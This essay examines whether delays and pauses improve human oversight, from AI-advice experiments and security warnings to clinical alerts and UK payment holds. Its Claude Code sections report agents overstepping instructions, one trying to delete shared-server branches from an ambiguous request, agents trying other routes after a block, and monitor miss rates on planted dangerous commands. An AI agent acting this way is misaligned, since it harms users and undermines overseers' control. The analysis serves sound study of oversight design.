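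People who got the chatbot late scored almost exactly the same as people who never got it, so we can't credit the chatbot with their good scores. It did make their essays less one-sided. When people had 30 minutes, the number of arguments for the offer and the number against it differed by an average of 3.42 in essays by those who got the chatbot late and 4.41 in essays by those without it, although both groups made about the same number of arguments overall. Eight of the people with late access had written only arguments against the offer before the chatbot appeared. In the last ten minutes, they added an average of about two arguments in favour that the chatbot had also mentioned.

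A bank could use its software in the same way, asking the employee to write down her reasons for releasing the payment before showing her the software's reasons for stopping it. But the council members' decision had no right answer, and the scores measured how well people argued. An employee can write a balanced, well-sourced note and still release a fraudulent payment.

The ten-minute results also show that adding time differs from rearranging it. If the bank gives the employee an extra 20 minutes to read the file before the software's advice appears, she still has her usual time to consider the advice. But if she has to clear the case in ten minutes, hiding the advice for most of that time takes away time she needs to check it.

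### Ten seconds after the advice

A wait after the AI gives its advice gives people who already have a view time to compare the two. Someone who hasn't formed a view may instead spend the wait finding reasons to agree with the AI (see the earlier discussion of anchoring).

In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) gave each participant 30 science questions with two possible answers. For each question, participants first answered alone, so that they had a view of their own. They then saw a simulated AI's answer and confidence level, and gave a final answer. After learning the correct answer, they rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. Participants were right 67% of the time on their own and the AI was right 71% of the time, so its advice was worth considering but often wrong.

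The researchers wanted to intervene only when trust was very high or very low. A related test with doctors suggests why. Doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust in it was high, compared with 8% when their trust was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low, compared with 40% otherwise.

In the science task, participants who had just rated their trust at 9 or 10 saw the next piece of advice with a request to consider it carefully, and had to wait ten seconds before giving a final answer. This pause reduced over-reliance and made their final answers more accurate. Participants who rated their trust below 5 saw the message "AI is thinking..." for ten seconds before the advice appeared. That message didn't help them use the advice better or answer more accurately.

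These results don't show that a wait works after the advice and fails before it, because the two interventions also differed in other ways. One was meant to make people more sceptical and the other less so, and only the first included a request to think. The request may have had little effect on its own, since telling doctors to be careful did not improve their diagnoses in the trials described earlier. But *Adjust for Trust* did not test either the request or the wait on its own.

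Everyone in the science task also had time to think before seeing any advice. The answer buttons stayed locked for the first ten seconds of each question, and participants then had to commit to an answer. The "thinking" message added a second wait after they had already done the thinking that a wait is supposed to encourage. Its failure therefore doesn't contradict the results from *To Trust or to Think*, where people in the 30-second condition had not yet answered when they waited.

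The two experiments also measure over-reliance differently. *To Trust or to Think* counts every wrong recommendation that a participant followed. Srinivasan and Thomason count only cases in which the participant first disagreed with the AI's wrong answer and then switched to it. If the employee already believes a fraudulent payment is genuine and the software labels it genuine too, her approval counts as over-reliance under the first method but not the second, because the software didn't change her mind. The two experiments' percentages are therefore not comparable, and the second method can't show whether a delay helps when the person and the AI make the same mistake.

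Another part of the study suggests that a 15-second wait isn't enough by itself to reduce under-reliance. Some participants saw an explanation supporting the AI's answer, and had to wait 15 seconds before making a final decision, only when their trust was low. This reduced under-reliance by 13% to 31%, depending on the task. Other participants got an explanation and the same wait on every question, and their results were less consistent. On one version of the science task, they rejected more good advice when their trust was low than people who got no explanations. The researchers suspect that seeing so many misleading explanations had made them lose faith in explanations generally.

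These results suggest using delays selectively, but a bank would struggle to copy the method, which relied on participants reporting their trust after every question. The researchers tried to infer trust from events such as the AI's recent successes and failures instead, but their best estimate had a correlation of only about 0.5 with reported trust, and none reliably identified the moments of very high or low trust. Participants also learned immediately whether the AI had been right. A bank employee may not find out for weeks that a payment she released was fraudulent, and may never find out that one she refused was genuine, so her trust could stay too high or too low for a long time.

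High trust can be justified. If the software is much better than the employee at spotting fraud, she should usually follow it, and pausing whenever her trust is high would mostly delay correct decisions. Srinivasan and Thomason suggest comparing a person's trust with the system's actual reliability.

### Waiting or working

In all these experiments, people could think while they waited, and most had something to do. In *Who Thinks First?*, Su, Rimell and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the effect of time from the effect of work. They asked 398 people to write a short essay on the four-day working week, using summaries of four sources.

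From the start, one group could use a chatbot that wrote text for them, and a second group had no AI. A third group began with a chatbot that gave guidance but would not write the essay. Each person in that group got the writing tool only when their draft contained a position and at least one argument for it. A fourth group also began with the guidance. Each person in it was paired with someone in the third group and was supposed to get the writing tool after the same number of minutes, whatever was in their draft.

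Elapsed time turned out to be a poor measure of how much work people had done. Sixty people in the fourth group received the writing tool on schedule. When it arrived, 38 of them had not yet written a position and a supporting argument, and 16 of those 38 had written nothing. Likewise, unlocking the release button at two o'clock doesn't show the bank whether the employee has read the file.

But the experiment doesn't show that requiring work led to better judgement. After writing, everyone evaluated eight passages about the same sources without AI help. Half of the passages misreported the evidence or drew conclusions that didn't follow from it. The four groups judged between 62% and 66% of the passages correctly, and the differences were not significant. People who had earned access identified the flaw in 44% of the flawed passages, compared with 45% for those who had only waited.

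People who had earned access finished the evaluation sooner, in about 17 minutes on average, compared with 20 for the timed group and 22 for people who had the writing tool from the start. Su and colleagues suggest that the early effort gave the earned-access group a better understanding of the sources, which saved time later. That group had spent about five minutes longer on their essays than people with immediate access, so the two groups' total times were about the same.

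The comparison with the timed group has two serious weaknesses. The researchers randomly assigned people to the first three groups but recruited the timed group separately and later, so its members may have been slower evaluators. Also, 34 of its 94 members never got the writing tool. Twelve finished before it was due, eight were paired with someone who never earned it, and 14 did not get it because the timer stopped working after 20 minutes. In the group that had to earn access, only nine of 107 never got the tool.

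These missed unlocks also make it harder to interpret how much people copied. Text taken word for word from the chatbot made up 47% of the average essay when the writing tool was available immediately, 27% when people had to earn it and 25% when they had to wait for it. More than a third of the timed group never had a tool that would write text for them, so the last two figures may not mean that a timer limits copying as well as a work requirement does.

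Writing an essay also differs from deciding whether to approve something. The writers produced their own text, whereas the employee has to look for a reason to stop someone else's payment, often without knowing whether there is one. The passage evaluation is closer to her job, but it involved no waiting and no AI advice. Who Thinks First? is therefore good evidence that people may do little during a wait, but only indirect evidence about how to improve approval decisions.

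Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested a task closer to approval. Their 214 participants reviewed an AI's plan for a piece of writing and decided whether the resulting draft was ready. Before reviewing the draft, one group had to identify the assumptions behind the plan, a second considered how the result would change if a key step were different, and a third did both. A fourth group had no such questions.

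The question about assumptions reduced over-reliance the most and did not increase mental effort. Participants nevertheless considered the what-if question more helpful, so people don't always recognize what helps them. Asking both questions seemed no better than asking about assumptions alone, and possibly worse, although answering both presumably takes longer. What people do before deciding evidently matters, not only how long they take. The experiment had no group that waited without a question, so it can't show how much of the benefit came from the interruption itself.

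### What a slow answer seems to mean

A delay can also change what people think of the software. An employee who watches it "analyse" a payment for 20 seconds may assume it is doing a thorough job, even if the answer was ready at once.

Tan and colleagues tested this with 240 American adults who regularly used AI assistants. Participants used a chatbot for either creative tasks, such as writing a slogan, or advice tasks, such as weighing a promotion against a new job. The same model answered everyone, but its answers began to appear after two, nine or 20 seconds. During the wait, the screen showed only a pulsing cursor, with no message that the chatbot was thinking.

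People who waited longer rated the chatbot's answers as more thoughtful. On a scale from 1 to 7, average ratings for thoughtfulness were 5.76 after two seconds, 6.09 after nine and 6.11 after 20. Ratings for usefulness were also higher after nine seconds than after two. The delay had no significant effect on how much people trusted the information, how often they sent new requests or how often they copied the chatbot's text.

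A longer wait increased perceived thoughtfulness by only about a third of a point, and the study didn't test whether it led people to accept more wrong answers. It therefore shows only a possible cause of over-reliance. Still, that increase is undeserved if the delay has nothing to do with how the machine produced its answer.

Participants' comments also suggest that people do not naturally use such a wait to think. Of the 140 who noticed a delay, 43 took it as a sign that the AI was thinking or processing, and 63 said it had little or no effect on them. Only five described using the time productively, for example to reread the instructions or plan their next request. These people were waiting for help with their own requests and nobody had asked them to form a view, so an employee with a file open might use the time better. But their comments cast doubt on the assumption behind the 30-second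 wait in *To Trust or to Think*, that people would work out their own answer while the AI appeared to be busy.

A slow answer can also damage confidence. Tan and colleagues cite work by Riemer and colleagues suggesting that people used to a certain speed can become less confident in a system when its answers come unexpectedly slowly or quickly. People who expect speed may take a delay as a sign of incompetence or failure. Some participants in the 20-second group reacted this way, and one wondered whether the internet connection had dropped. The same delay might therefore lead one employee to trust the software too much and another to ignore a correct warning, depending on what each thinks the software is doing.

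A long wait is sometimes a sign of a more accurate answer, because many chatbots have a slower mode that reasons at greater length and often does better. An artificial delay gives the same signal without the extra accuracy. The "AI is thinking" message in *Adjust for Trust* also falsely indicated that the AI was doing additional reasoning.

Tan and colleagues discuss whether such delays are a form of deception. A false message about the delay may not be harmless, even if it gives people time to reflect. People can't easily check how long a machine needed, and those who know least about the subject may be the most likely to trust a slow answer too much.

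A bank can avoid this problem by making clear that it added the delay itself. It could display a message that the software's recommendation is ready and will appear once the employee has recorded her view. She would then have no reason to treat the delay as evidence about the quality of the advice, and she would know what the bank expects her to do in the meantime.

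## Can a delay stop people approving out of habit?

In the experiments with AI advice, people typically judged a few dozen cases at most, but the bank employee may open that many flags in a morning, nearly all of them harmless.

### How attention fades

*Habituation* is the weakening of a response to a repeated signal. The definition in *Investigation the role of contrast on habituation and sensitisation effects* excludes weakening caused by tired senses or muscles, which makes habituation a kind of learning. The employee can still see the red flag, but she has learned that it rarely means anything.

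People can become habituated to a message very quickly. *Harnessing the Challenges and Solutions to Improve Security Warnings* describes an experiment in which the time people spent on a repeated message fell from about 15 seconds to two within three exposures. Redesigning a warning may not help for long, or at all. *When information security depends on font size* points out that people can be habituated to a warning they have never seen because it looks like others they have seen.

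Some inattention is sensible. If one flag in 1,000 is a real fraud, an employee who studied every file as closely as her first would spend nearly all her time on honest customers. But if she only glances at each file, she only glances at the fraud too. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites a mock baggage-screening task in which the miss rate quadrupled when the share of bags containing a target fell from 50% to 1%. Trained radiologists and airport security officers also have higher miss rates when targets are rare.

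Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for targets that were either rare or common. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, they attribute most misses of rare targets to wandering attention. If the same is true of the employee, an hour with nothing to do could make things worse.

### One dangerous command among many harmless ones

The most detailed recent figures on habitual approval come from Claude Code, a program from the AI company Anthropic that writes software and runs commands on the user's computer. In its manual mode, it asks for permission before it acts. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these prompts. Most of the commands are probably harmless, so a careful user might approve nearly all of them too. But users reject 39% of the plans the program presents for a piece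 of work.

Anthropic also commissioned a study of 1,053 paid testers, who did coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The testers blocked 13.6% of these commands. The rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automated check, which judges each command before it runs, blocked 89% of the same commands.

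The share of dangerous commands that testers caught fell from 17% early in the session to 5% later, as we would expect from habituation. Unless the timing of the dangerous command was randomised, testers who saw it late may also have differed in other ways, such as clicking faster. But testers let through 83% of the dangerous commands even early on, so habits formed during the session explain only a small part of the misses. Some testers may have brought the habit from other work. Others may not have recognised the danger, or may not have cared, since the code wasn't theirs and they knew somebody was evaluating them.

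The study did not test a delay. Judging by its figures, a delay that only restored the attention testers had at the start would probably still leave five out of six dangerous commands unblocked. To do better, it would have to make people more careful than they were at the start.

Data from real use support the same conclusion, though they come from Anthropic, which sells the product and has an interest in the result. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged for review, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. Users weren't randomly assigned to the two modes, so differences in their work could explain some of the gap.

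### Delays on security warnings

Computer security researchers have tested delays of a few seconds on people about to do something risky. In *Your Attention Please*, Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues (2013) looked for ways to make people read the one line in a dialog box that matters. In their first experiment, people reviewing online games reached a site that seemed to need Microsoft software. The installation window named the publisher as either Microsoft or "Miicr0s0ft". The table shows how many people went ahead with the installation under five of the window designs.

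| Design of the window | Installed from the fake publisher | Installed from the real publisher |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 61% | 63% |
| Publisher's name in yellow on black | 39% | 65% |
| Moving highlight that ends at the name | 43% | 70% |
| Moving highlight, install button locked for five seconds | 31% | 60% |
| Retype the name to unlock the button | 32% | 60% |

With the ordinary window, people hardly distinguished between the two publishers. Most of the improvement in telling them apart came with the highlight. Adding a delay to the highlight cut installations from the fake publisher by 11 percentage points and from the real one by 10, so the delay seems mainly to have made people less willing to install anything.

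A second experiment, on whether to grant a game extra permissions, had results in the same direction. Doubling the delay from five seconds to ten lowered approvals of dangerous requests from 27% to 19%, and approvals of harmless ones from 36% to 24%. Only about 35 people saw each version, so these differences could be due to chance.

These participants saw the window only once. To test the effect of repetition, Bravo-Lillo and colleagues paid 872 other people to dismiss the same box repeatedly for up to two and a half minutes. One line in the box counted how many they had dismissed, then changed to an instruction to press "No" and finish early. With an ordinary box, 14% of people pressed "No" the first time the instruction appeared. With the moving highlight and a delay, 59% did, and when people had to retype the line, 73% did.

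Yellow text, which had worked well in the first experiment, did little better than the ordinary box here. Drawing attention to the line apparently stops working once people are used to it, whereas blocking the click still had a large effect after about 22 repetitions. But every delay in the experiment came with something that also drew attention to the line, so we can't tell what a delay alone would have done. People annoyed by the wait also had more reason to try the "No" button.

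Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues, in *Harder to Ignore* (2014), repeated the test and added groups who saw the box only a few times. In the ordinary version, the share of people who responded to the change fell by two-thirds with heavy repetition. Some of the attention-drawing designs also lost some of their effect, but the two that made people interact with the changing text did not.

Several studies have tried short delays against phishing, in which an email tricks people into opening a harmful link. People detected 85% of phishing links with the tool in *TORPEDO* (2016), compared with 43% using an ordinary email display. The tool briefly disabled each link, but it also displayed the link's real address with the important part highlighted. *Pause for a Cybersecurity Cause* (Antonucci, 2021) reports that the method that worked best in a field study with 107 participants also combined a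 delay with a warning, using a three-second countdown and red warning text.

Petelka, Berens and colleagues (2025), in *Restricting the Link*, came closer to isolating the effect of the delay. They asked 1,320 people to check the links in 15 emails, three of which were phishing. Most participants saw a warning with the real address when they pointed at a suspicious link. People whose warning included a delay of two to five seconds clicked on 42.2% of the phishing links, compared with 50.5% for those with no delay. The length of the delay made no significant difference. Requiring people to click on the address inside the warning, so that they had to look at it, worked somewhat better than a delay.

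The delay also made people less likely to open a safe link that had been wrongly flagged. It didn't make them look for much longer. On average they pointed at each phishing link for about 2.1 seconds with a delay and 1.8 without. Two participants thought the software was using the time to check the link, so the link must be safe once it became clickable. A bank employee might form the same dangerous belief about a release button that unlocks by itself.

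Participants clicked on fewer phishing links as they saw more warnings, the opposite of what habituation would cause. But each person saw only four warnings, and three of those were correct. An employee who received flags that were right three times out of four would have little reason to ignore them.

A warning can also slow people down without improving their choices. *The Impact of Multidimensional Warning Messages on Payment Security Behavior* reports that fraud warnings made people take longer over mobile payments, especially when the risk was moderate, and interprets this as a shift from habit to deliberate evaluation. That may be right, but reaction times alone can't show whether people became better at recognising fraud.

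### Alerts that doctors override

Hospital software warns doctors when a prescription may be dangerous, and they dismiss most of the warnings. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* reports a median override rate of 87% for drug interaction alerts. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* reports that doctors at one hospital overrode 92% of 7,098 such alerts. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* describes how false alarms can make overriding a habit, so that doctors also overlook alerts that could prevent harm.

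A high override rate doesn't prove that doctors are dismissing alerts out of habit, though. At one large medical centre, a later review judged 92% of the alerts clinically insignificant, so a doctor who judged every alert correctly would still have dismissed that many. The centre then redesigned the system to produce 75% fewer alerts, and doctors accepted the new version more readily.

Clinicians take a well-targeted alert more seriously. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* examined an alert about certain painkillers for patients whose genes make them break the drugs down slowly. Clinicians accepted 63% of 2,361 alerts, and the yearly rate stayed between 60% and 66% from 2020 to 2024. They accepted 40% when the patient had taken one of these painkillers before and 96% when the patient had not. A purely habitual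 response would not vary so much with the patient's history.

The best evidence that a delay can keep working comes from five emergency departments in New York City. When doctors there began an ordering session, they had to confirm the patient's identity in a window that kept them from continuing for at least 2.5 seconds. According to a summary from NEJM, orders for the wrong patient fell from 2.0 to 1.4 per 1,000. Two years later the rate was still about 25% below its original level, even though doctors had seen the window at every session.

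The doctors had something to check during those seconds, so the result is also evidence for the check. Columbia University's *Our Impact* describes a randomised trial in which some clinicians had to confirm the patient's identity with a click and others had to retype the patient's initials, gender and age. Both steps reduced wrong-patient orders without a fixed delay, and retyping reduced them by about 41%. *The Hospitalist* (2015) notes that the New York study could count only mistakes that somebody had noticed and corrected.

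### How people get round a delay

A delay that applies to every request soon becomes part of the routine. An employee learns that the approval button unlocks after a minute, so she answers an email and clicks when she comes back. She might open ten payments in separate tabs, let the timers run at the same time and approve all ten in a row. *SoK* (2022), a review of research on phishing, warns that people may just wait out a delay on a link, and that annoyance may make them act more impulsively afterwards.

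Software users can often avoid the prompts completely. Petelka and colleagues give the example of Proton Mail, an email service that asks people to confirm every link they open. One click on the message's "Don't ask again" button removes this protection from all future links.

Many Claude Code users have similarly avoided approval prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the permission prompts bypassed. Anthropic also reports that 62% of users have at some point bypassed the prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for typed system commands. About half of command-line users have written rules that approve some commands in advance, and some of these rules allow almost any command.

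A delay could improve the decisions people make at prompts but leave them less safe overall, if it leads more of them to bypass the prompts. Suppose users block 14% of dangerous commands when they see a prompt, and bypass the prompts in 25% of sessions. If dangerous commands are equally common in all sessions, users stop 10.5% of them. Now suppose a delay raises the blocking rate to 20% but annoys so many users that they bypass the prompts in half of all sessions. They then stop only 10% of dangerous commands. The figures for the delay are invented, but they show how researchers who studied only people who still saw the prompts could wrongly conclude that a delay had made users safer.

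A bank can prevent its employees from switching off a delay, but it may find it harder to stop a manager with a growing queue from raising the threshold at which the software flags a payment.

### Asking people less often

Anthropic addressed this by reducing the number of decisions users have to make. Its automated check allows commands it classifies as safe and blocks those it classifies as risky. After a block, the program usually tries another way to do the job. If the check blocks three commands in a row, or 20 in a session, the user has to approve commands manually again.

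A filter like this could also help people stay alert, because more of the commands they review would be dangerous. An earlier post, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reports that the check blocked 0.4% of ordinary commands and missed 17% of real cases in which the program had overstepped its instructions. Suppose that ten of every 10,000 commands are dangerous, and that a person reviews everything the check blocks. She would see about 48 commands, of which eight would be dangerous. That is about one in six, compared with one in 1,000 if she reviewed every command.

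People could also approve a whole plan and leave the individual steps to the software. The 39% rejection rate for plans suggests that users read them. But a user may reject a plan because she wants the work done differently, so the figure doesn't show that people are good at spotting dangerous plans.

Broad approvals also tend to be vague. Anthropic describes a user who asked the program to "clean up old branches", meaning old versions of code. The program tried to delete copies on a shared server, when the user may have meant only those on her own computer. Anthropic found that the automated check has trouble with this kind of ambiguity. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. If people make fewer and larger decisions, the software has to infer more from each one.

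The 17% miss rate comes from only 52 cases, so the true rate could be quite different. In the blog post *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) accepts that the check is better than constantly asking people to approve actions. He also notes that it missed 11% of the planted commands, and he wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about deliberate attacks. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

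For those changes, a person who approves out of habit would add very little. The automated check missed 116 of the 1,053 planted commands, and the testers blocked only six of those 116, so combining the two would have raised the share blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%. A reviewer who saw only a few serious cases might well do better than testers who had been clicking through prompts, and would have less reason to resent a delay. The study did not test that arrangement.

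## What has to happen during the wait?

A reviewer who gets only a few serious cases can spend time on each. Suppose the bank's software now settles most flags without the employee, and the £40,000 payment is one of five that reach her on a Monday. The bank still has to hold the money while she works, get her own opinion, find facts she lacks and give somebody the power to refuse the payment. It also needs a rule for what happens to the payment if nobody decides in time.

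### Holding the action

A wait protects people only if the action can't do damage in the meantime. In a nuclear plant, automatic systems provide that protection for the first half-hour after an accident. At the bank, the money stays in the customer's account.

Trying to recover a scam payment later is a poor substitute for stopping it during the wait. Frontier Economics found that after reimbursement became mandatory, firms that had sent scam payments recovered only 16% of the value of reimbursable claims. They recovered some or all of the money in 28% of cases.

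A hold also has to cover other ways of doing the same thing. When the Financial Conduct Authority consulted on its guidance, respondents warned that a customer who trusts the fraudster may react to a refusal by paying through another provider. She would then lose her money even though the bank had stopped its own payment. The final guidance makes clear that the bank may try to talk her out of paying by another route. Software agents that try another way after a block pose a similar problem.

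### Forming a view before anyone proposes an answer

The employee should reach her own view before she sees the software's advice, because the advice can anchor her judgment, as discussed earlier. A colleague's advice can anchor her too. If he opens the discussion with "I'd release it", they will probably talk about whether to release the payment before they have worked out what is odd about it.

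The psychologist Norman Maier proposed that a group should discuss a problem as thoroughly as possible before anybody suggests a solution. Once somebody proposes one, the group argues about its merits, people become attached to their own suggestions, and better ideas may never come up. Robyn Dawes describes Maier's reasoning and one of his experiments in *Rational Choice in an Uncertain World* (1988).

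In the experiment, people played three assembly workers and their foreman. The workers rotated between three jobs of different difficulty, mainly because the ablest got bored staying in one job. An efficiency expert had calculated that output would rise by 20% if each worker stayed in the job that best matched his ability. Groups without Maier's rule soon began arguing about productivity versus boredom. Groups with the rule were much more likely to find a compromise in which the two abler workers swapped jobs and the third kept the easiest one. This raised output by 19% and spared the ablest worker from boredom.

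The experiment supports the rule for problems with a good answer that nobody has yet mentioned. An approver usually sees only two buttons, so the rule would help her most when there is a third option. For example, the employee might suggest that the customer send £10 first, then call the solicitor on a number from a public register to ask whether it has arrived. The rule also changes what people talk about, so Maier's result is not evidence that a silent delay would work.

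Daniel Kahneman, Dan Lovallo and Olivier Sibony developed a more formal procedure, the *mediating assessments protocol*, in *A Structured Approach to Strategic Decisions* (2019). It has three main steps:

1. Before looking at the case, choose a handful of separate questions that matter to the decision.
2. Answer each one from the facts, as independently of the others as possible, and give it a rating.
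3. Discuss the overall decision only when all the ratings are complete.

The bank employee might ask whether the purchase is real, whether the account belongs to the solicitor and whether somebody is pressing the customer to hurry. She would rate each question separately before writing "release" or "refuse". Otherwise, an early impression that the customer sounds sensible could influence all her other answers.

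Kahneman and his co-authors rely mainly on research showing that job interviewers predict candidates' performance better by rating separate qualities than by having an unstructured conversation. Kahneman saw this himself in the Israeli army in the 1950s, as he recounts in *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011). He had interviewers score recruits on six traits, one at a time, instead of forming a general impression. The total predicted the recruits' later performance much better than the old interviews had, though still far from perfectly. After scoring the traits, the interviewers also gave an overall intuitive rating, which was as accurate as the total.

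That last finding supports delaying a verdict without banning intuition. But the army changed the questions as well as the order, so we can't tell how much the delay contributed. Evidence from hiring is also only an indirect guide to fraud. A recruit's strength in one trait may make up for weakness in another, but a wrong account number should stop a payment even if everything else about it looks fine. A bank that averaged the ratings could release a payment it knew was going to the wrong person.

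Htin, in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, applies a similar idea to courts that use software to estimate the risk that a defendant will reoffend. Judges would have to enter their reasoning before seeing the software's score. If the two disagreed, the system would prompt the judge to reconcile them. Without this second step, a judge who has committed herself in writing may ignore good advice. Htin offers this as a legal proposal and does not test it.

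### Looking for facts that could change the answer

An enquiry is worth making only if some possible answer would lead to a different decision. In the earlier example, releasing a fraudulent payment costs £40,000 and refusing a genuine one costs £6,000. If p is the probability of fraud, the two choices have the same expected cost when:

p × £40,000 = (1 − p) × £6,000

This gives p = 6/46, or about 13%. The employee should refuse the payment if p is above that threshold and release it if p is below. For this payment, p starts at 10%, so she needs a fact that could raise it above 13%.

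She could ask the customer, "Are you sure?" Suppose 98% of customers who aren't being deceived say yes, but so do 90% of those who are, because they believe the fraudster. Or she could ring the solicitor on a number from a public register and ask whether the account is theirs. Suppose the answer is right 99% of the time. These figures are invented, but they show how much more she can learn from the second question.

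| Question | Answer | Probability of fraud afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Is the customer sure? | Yes | 9% |
| | No | 36% |
| Is this the solicitor's account? | Yes | 0.1% |
| | No | 92% |

Asking the customer can help, because a "no" would change the decision, but nine out of ten victims would say yes and lose their money. The telephone call would catch 99 out of 100. If a bank held every payment for a day and used that time only to ask customers whether they were sure, it would have long delays and complete records but still have a high miss rate.

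The employee should therefore decide before the call which answer would make her refuse. Deciding in advance also makes it harder for her to explain away an unwelcome answer.

### Someone who can say no

If the solicitor says the account isn't theirs, somebody has to be able to stop the payment. An employee with formal authority to stop it may still lack that authority in practice. If releasing the payment takes one click, while refusing it takes a written justification and a manager's signature, a busy employee will lean towards releasing it. The bank could require the same short note for either choice.

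People also need some protection from blame. Htin describes social workers who use predictive software to help decide child welfare cases. They face blame for ignoring the data if they override the software and a tragedy follows, but also for any discrimination that results from following it. Htin calls a worker in this position a "liability sponge" because they absorb responsibility for failures in the system's design.

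A delay can make an employee look more responsible for a bad decision without helping her make a better one. If she releases a fraudulent payment after three seconds, investigators may ask why the bank gave her so little time. If she releases it after an hour, she appears from the record to have considered it carefully, even if the solicitor's office was closed and she had nothing new to consider. Unless the bank also gives her more authority or information, the extra hour mainly helps the bank defend itself.

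### When the time runs out

Sometimes nobody has decided by the deadline. The default then applies, although whoever wrote it knew nothing about the case.

At a 10% probability of fraud, approval is the cheaper default. But fraud may be more common among the payments still undecided when the hold ends, because a fraudster may tell the customer not to take calls from her bank. Suppose 60% of deceived customers can't be reached during the hold, compared with 10% of honest ones. Among the customers who can't be reached, the probability of fraud is then 40%. Refusal becomes cheaper at 13%, so approving these payments by default, based on the average risk, would be a mistake.

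| | Approve on expiry | Refuse on expiry |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of an overworked reviewer | Harmful actions go ahead | Legitimate actions fail |
| Who gains by stalling | Someone who wants a bad action to pass | Someone who wants to block an action without giving a reason |
| Best suited to | Actions that are easy to undo and costly to delay | Actions that are hard to undo and easy to request again |

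Approval by default can let a dangerous action through before the check on it is finished. Under American law, a licensed dealer may generally complete a gun sale if the FBI hasn't finished its background check within three business days. Dylann Roof bought a pistol this way in April 2015, because the FBI had not found the record that would have barred him. Two months later he killed nine people at a church in Charleston. The FBI's director, James Comey, acknowledged that Roof should not have been able to buy the gun.

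One terrible case doesn't prove that refusal would be the better default. Refusing by default would let the authorities block lawful sales indefinitely by leaving checks unfinished, which is the main argument for the existing rule. A refusal default therefore needs some way to make the reviewer act, such as a right to complain or a second deadline.

An organisation can also pass undecided cases to a more senior person, but that person may not answer either. Whichever default it chooses, the organisation should count the cases in which the default applies because nobody answered in time. If the number is large, most of its oversight consists of applying the default.

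### Four days at a British bank

The UK's payment holds contain most of these parts. The conditions are in regulation 86 of *The Payment Services Regulations 2017* (2017), as the 2024 amendment changed it. If the customer orders her £40,000 payment on a Monday, and there are no public holidays that week, the process runs as follows:

1. **Monday:** The bank receives the order. Its software flags the payment, and an employee starts looking into it.
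2. **By the end of Tuesday:** The bank must have reasonable grounds for suspicion and must have told the customer about the delay.
3. **Until the end of Friday at the latest:** The bank may hold the payment for as long as its enquiries require.
4. **By the end of Friday:** The bank must have paid or refused.

If she places the order on a Thursday, the last day is the following Wednesday, because weekends don't count.

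According to the Financial Conduct Authority, reasonable grounds must have an objective factual basis and be more than speculation, but the bank doesn't have to know that there has been a fraud. The employee therefore has to establish these grounds before the long hold can begin. The notice to the customer should explain the risk, including why the bank is suspicious, well enough for her to understand it and think about it during the wait. The regulator also expects banks will probably need branch staff or a telephone line to answer her questions.

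The bank may contact the police or the bank that would receive the money, which might know that the account was opened last week. The four-day wait is of limited use if the receiving bank has the decisive information but doesn't share it. The regulator encourages banks to share this information, but respondents to its consultation said there was no legal framework or shared platform for exchanging it when a customer places the order. Frontier Economics later reported that attempts to make data sharing compulsory had stalled.

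The rules are less clear about what happens by default when the delay ends. Some respondents asked what a bank should do if it is still suspicious after the four days but has learned nothing new. The regulator answered that a delay doesn't change the conditions under which a bank may refuse a payment. The bank therefore needs grounds for refusal under the ordinary rules and its contract with the customer. If it has none, its normal duty to pay applies again, so the law favours approval.

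Judging by the official answers, nobody has published figures showing how well this works. A Treasury minister was asked how often banks had used the power in 2025 and how many frauds it had interrupted. She replied in a written answer to Parliament that the Treasury does not collect data on it (Blake, 2026, *Payments*).

The Financial Conduct Authority tells banks to record the grounds for each delay, its length, the value of the payment and whether they eventually paid or refused. Those records would show how often banks delay payments, but a refusal doesn't prove fraud. To calculate a miss rate, the share of fraudulent payments they failed to stop, banks would also have to find out which of the payments they released were fraudulent. Some respondents to the consultation suggested collecting figures on correct and mistaken delays.

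The closest thing to a result comes from one firm that Frontier Economics interviewed. After the firm introduced a system for holding and releasing riskier payments, its fraud losses were about half what it had forecast. But it had also introduced new detection models, clearer warnings and customer education, so it is unclear how much the hold contributed. The forecast may also have been too high.

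National fraud totals can't settle the matter, because they differ even on whether losses rose or fell. Seers, writing for Reuters, reports that losses from authorised push payment fraud rose 19% to £576.4 million in 2025, according to the trade body UK Finance, while Frontier Economics found that they fell. UK Finance explains that it counts a scam when the bank closes the claim, whereas Frontier Economics counts it when the victim makes the payment. Victims of investment scams often take many months to notice, so claims that banks closed in 2025 include many payments from before the hold existed.

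### Timelocks and the Beanstalk theft

Some financial projects run on a *blockchain*, a shared record that many computers maintain. People who hold a project's tokens vote on changes to its software, which may control hundreds of millions of dollars. A *timelock* is a program that delays an approved change before it takes effect.

Typically, someone publishes a proposal with its code, and the token holders vote. If it passes, the timelock puts it in a queue. During the delay, anyone can read the code, and users who dislike the change can often withdraw their money. Some projects also give a small group the power to cancel the change. When the delay ends, the change can go ahead. The widely copied timelock of Compound, a lending project, requires a delay of at least two days, and an approved change lapses if nobody carries it out within 14 days after the delay ends.

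If nobody objects during the delay, the change goes through by default. That is reasonable if the voters examined the proposal, but then few problems remain to be found. If they didn't examine it, the delay protects them only if somebody else examines the proposal in that time.

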